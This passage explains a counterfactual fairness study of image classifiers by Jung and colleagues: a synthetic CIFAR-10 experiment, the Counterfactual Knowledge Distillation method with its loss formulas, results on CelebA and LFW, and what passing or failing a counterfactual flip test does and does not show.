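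An artificial dataset avoids that problem. Jung and colleagues took small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of animals and vehicles, and divided its ten categories into two classes. Random noise stood in for sex, and a change of contrast for hair length. They could add or omit either one exactly, so they knew the true counterfactual of every picture. Counterfactual pairing kept the flip rate low however often noise and contrast occurred together, but the gap grew as the link between them became stronger. With the link at 80%, the gap was 33.23 points, compared with 27.46 for ordinary training. When the link was weak, pairing did not make the network more sensitive to contrast than ordinary training did.

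### Training for both kinds of fairness

*Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, the proposed remedy, uses an ordinary classifier as a teacher for a new one. Write $f_0$ for the teacher's internal response to an image and $f$ for the new classifier's. For the original $x_i$ and its edited version $x_i'$, the target is the teacher's average response

$$t_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_0(x_i) + f_0(x_i')\big)$$

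and training over $n$ pairs adds the penalty

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|f(x_i) - t_i\|_2^2 + \|f(x_i') - t_i\|_2^2\Big)$$

If the teacher's response is 0.8 for a woman and 0.4 for her masculine version, the new classifier learns to give the average, 0.6, for both. It also learns the teacher's response to hair, which is weaker than the response that counterfactual pairing produces. The full method adds the pairing penalty to this averaging.

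The choice of teacher strongly affects the gap. When Jung and colleagues used a classifier trained with counterfactual pairing as the teacher, the CelebA gap was 34.49 points instead of 13.23. On the artificial pictures, the gap fell steadily from 12.65 to 4.01 points as they used teachers that relied less on contrast. This supports their explanation better than the comparison of methods does, because only the teacher changed.

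The method has the smallest gap on both face collections, but not by much. On CelebA, MFD with edited copies came within about a point and had higher accuracy and fewer flips. The advantage is clearer on LFW, where the methods with similarly small gaps had about twice as many flips. Jung and colleagues also say that methods designed for group fairness hardly reduce flips. That fits the LFW results, but on CelebA reweighting and MFD removed about half of them. Using the same photographs for both measurements allows such comparisons, which an auditor with a different list of sex characteristics could repeat.

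### What a pass and a fail justify saying

If $M$ passes, a tester can say that changing the listed features with this editor, on photographs like these, rarely or never changed the answer. How low a flip rate the test can establish depends on the number of pairs. With no flips in 230 independent pairs, the true rate could still be about 1.3%, since a rate that high would produce no flips 5% of the time. A pass doesn't show that $M$ is accurate, that it makes equally many errors on men and women, or that its answers don't depend on hair, clothes and other features that the edit left alone. To claim equal error rates, the tester has to measure them on unedited photographs of both groups.

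If $M$ fails and the controls rule out editing traces, lighting and a change of identity, the tester can say that $M$ responds to at least one of the features that the edit changed. This refutes a developer's claim that the output doesn't depend on any of them. The failure doesn't show which feature was responsible, so with the nine-feature list it could come from the beard alone. To find out, the tester needs separate edits, including one that changes hair length and make-up too, since a model may respond to a combination of features differently from how it responds to each one alone.

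To call a failed test discrimination, one must also argue that the people in the two pictures should have got the same answer. This is easy to argue for a smile detector, because the mouth hasn't changed. It is harder for a system that recommends clothes or hairstyles, because some customers may want the recommendations to depend on sex and others may not.
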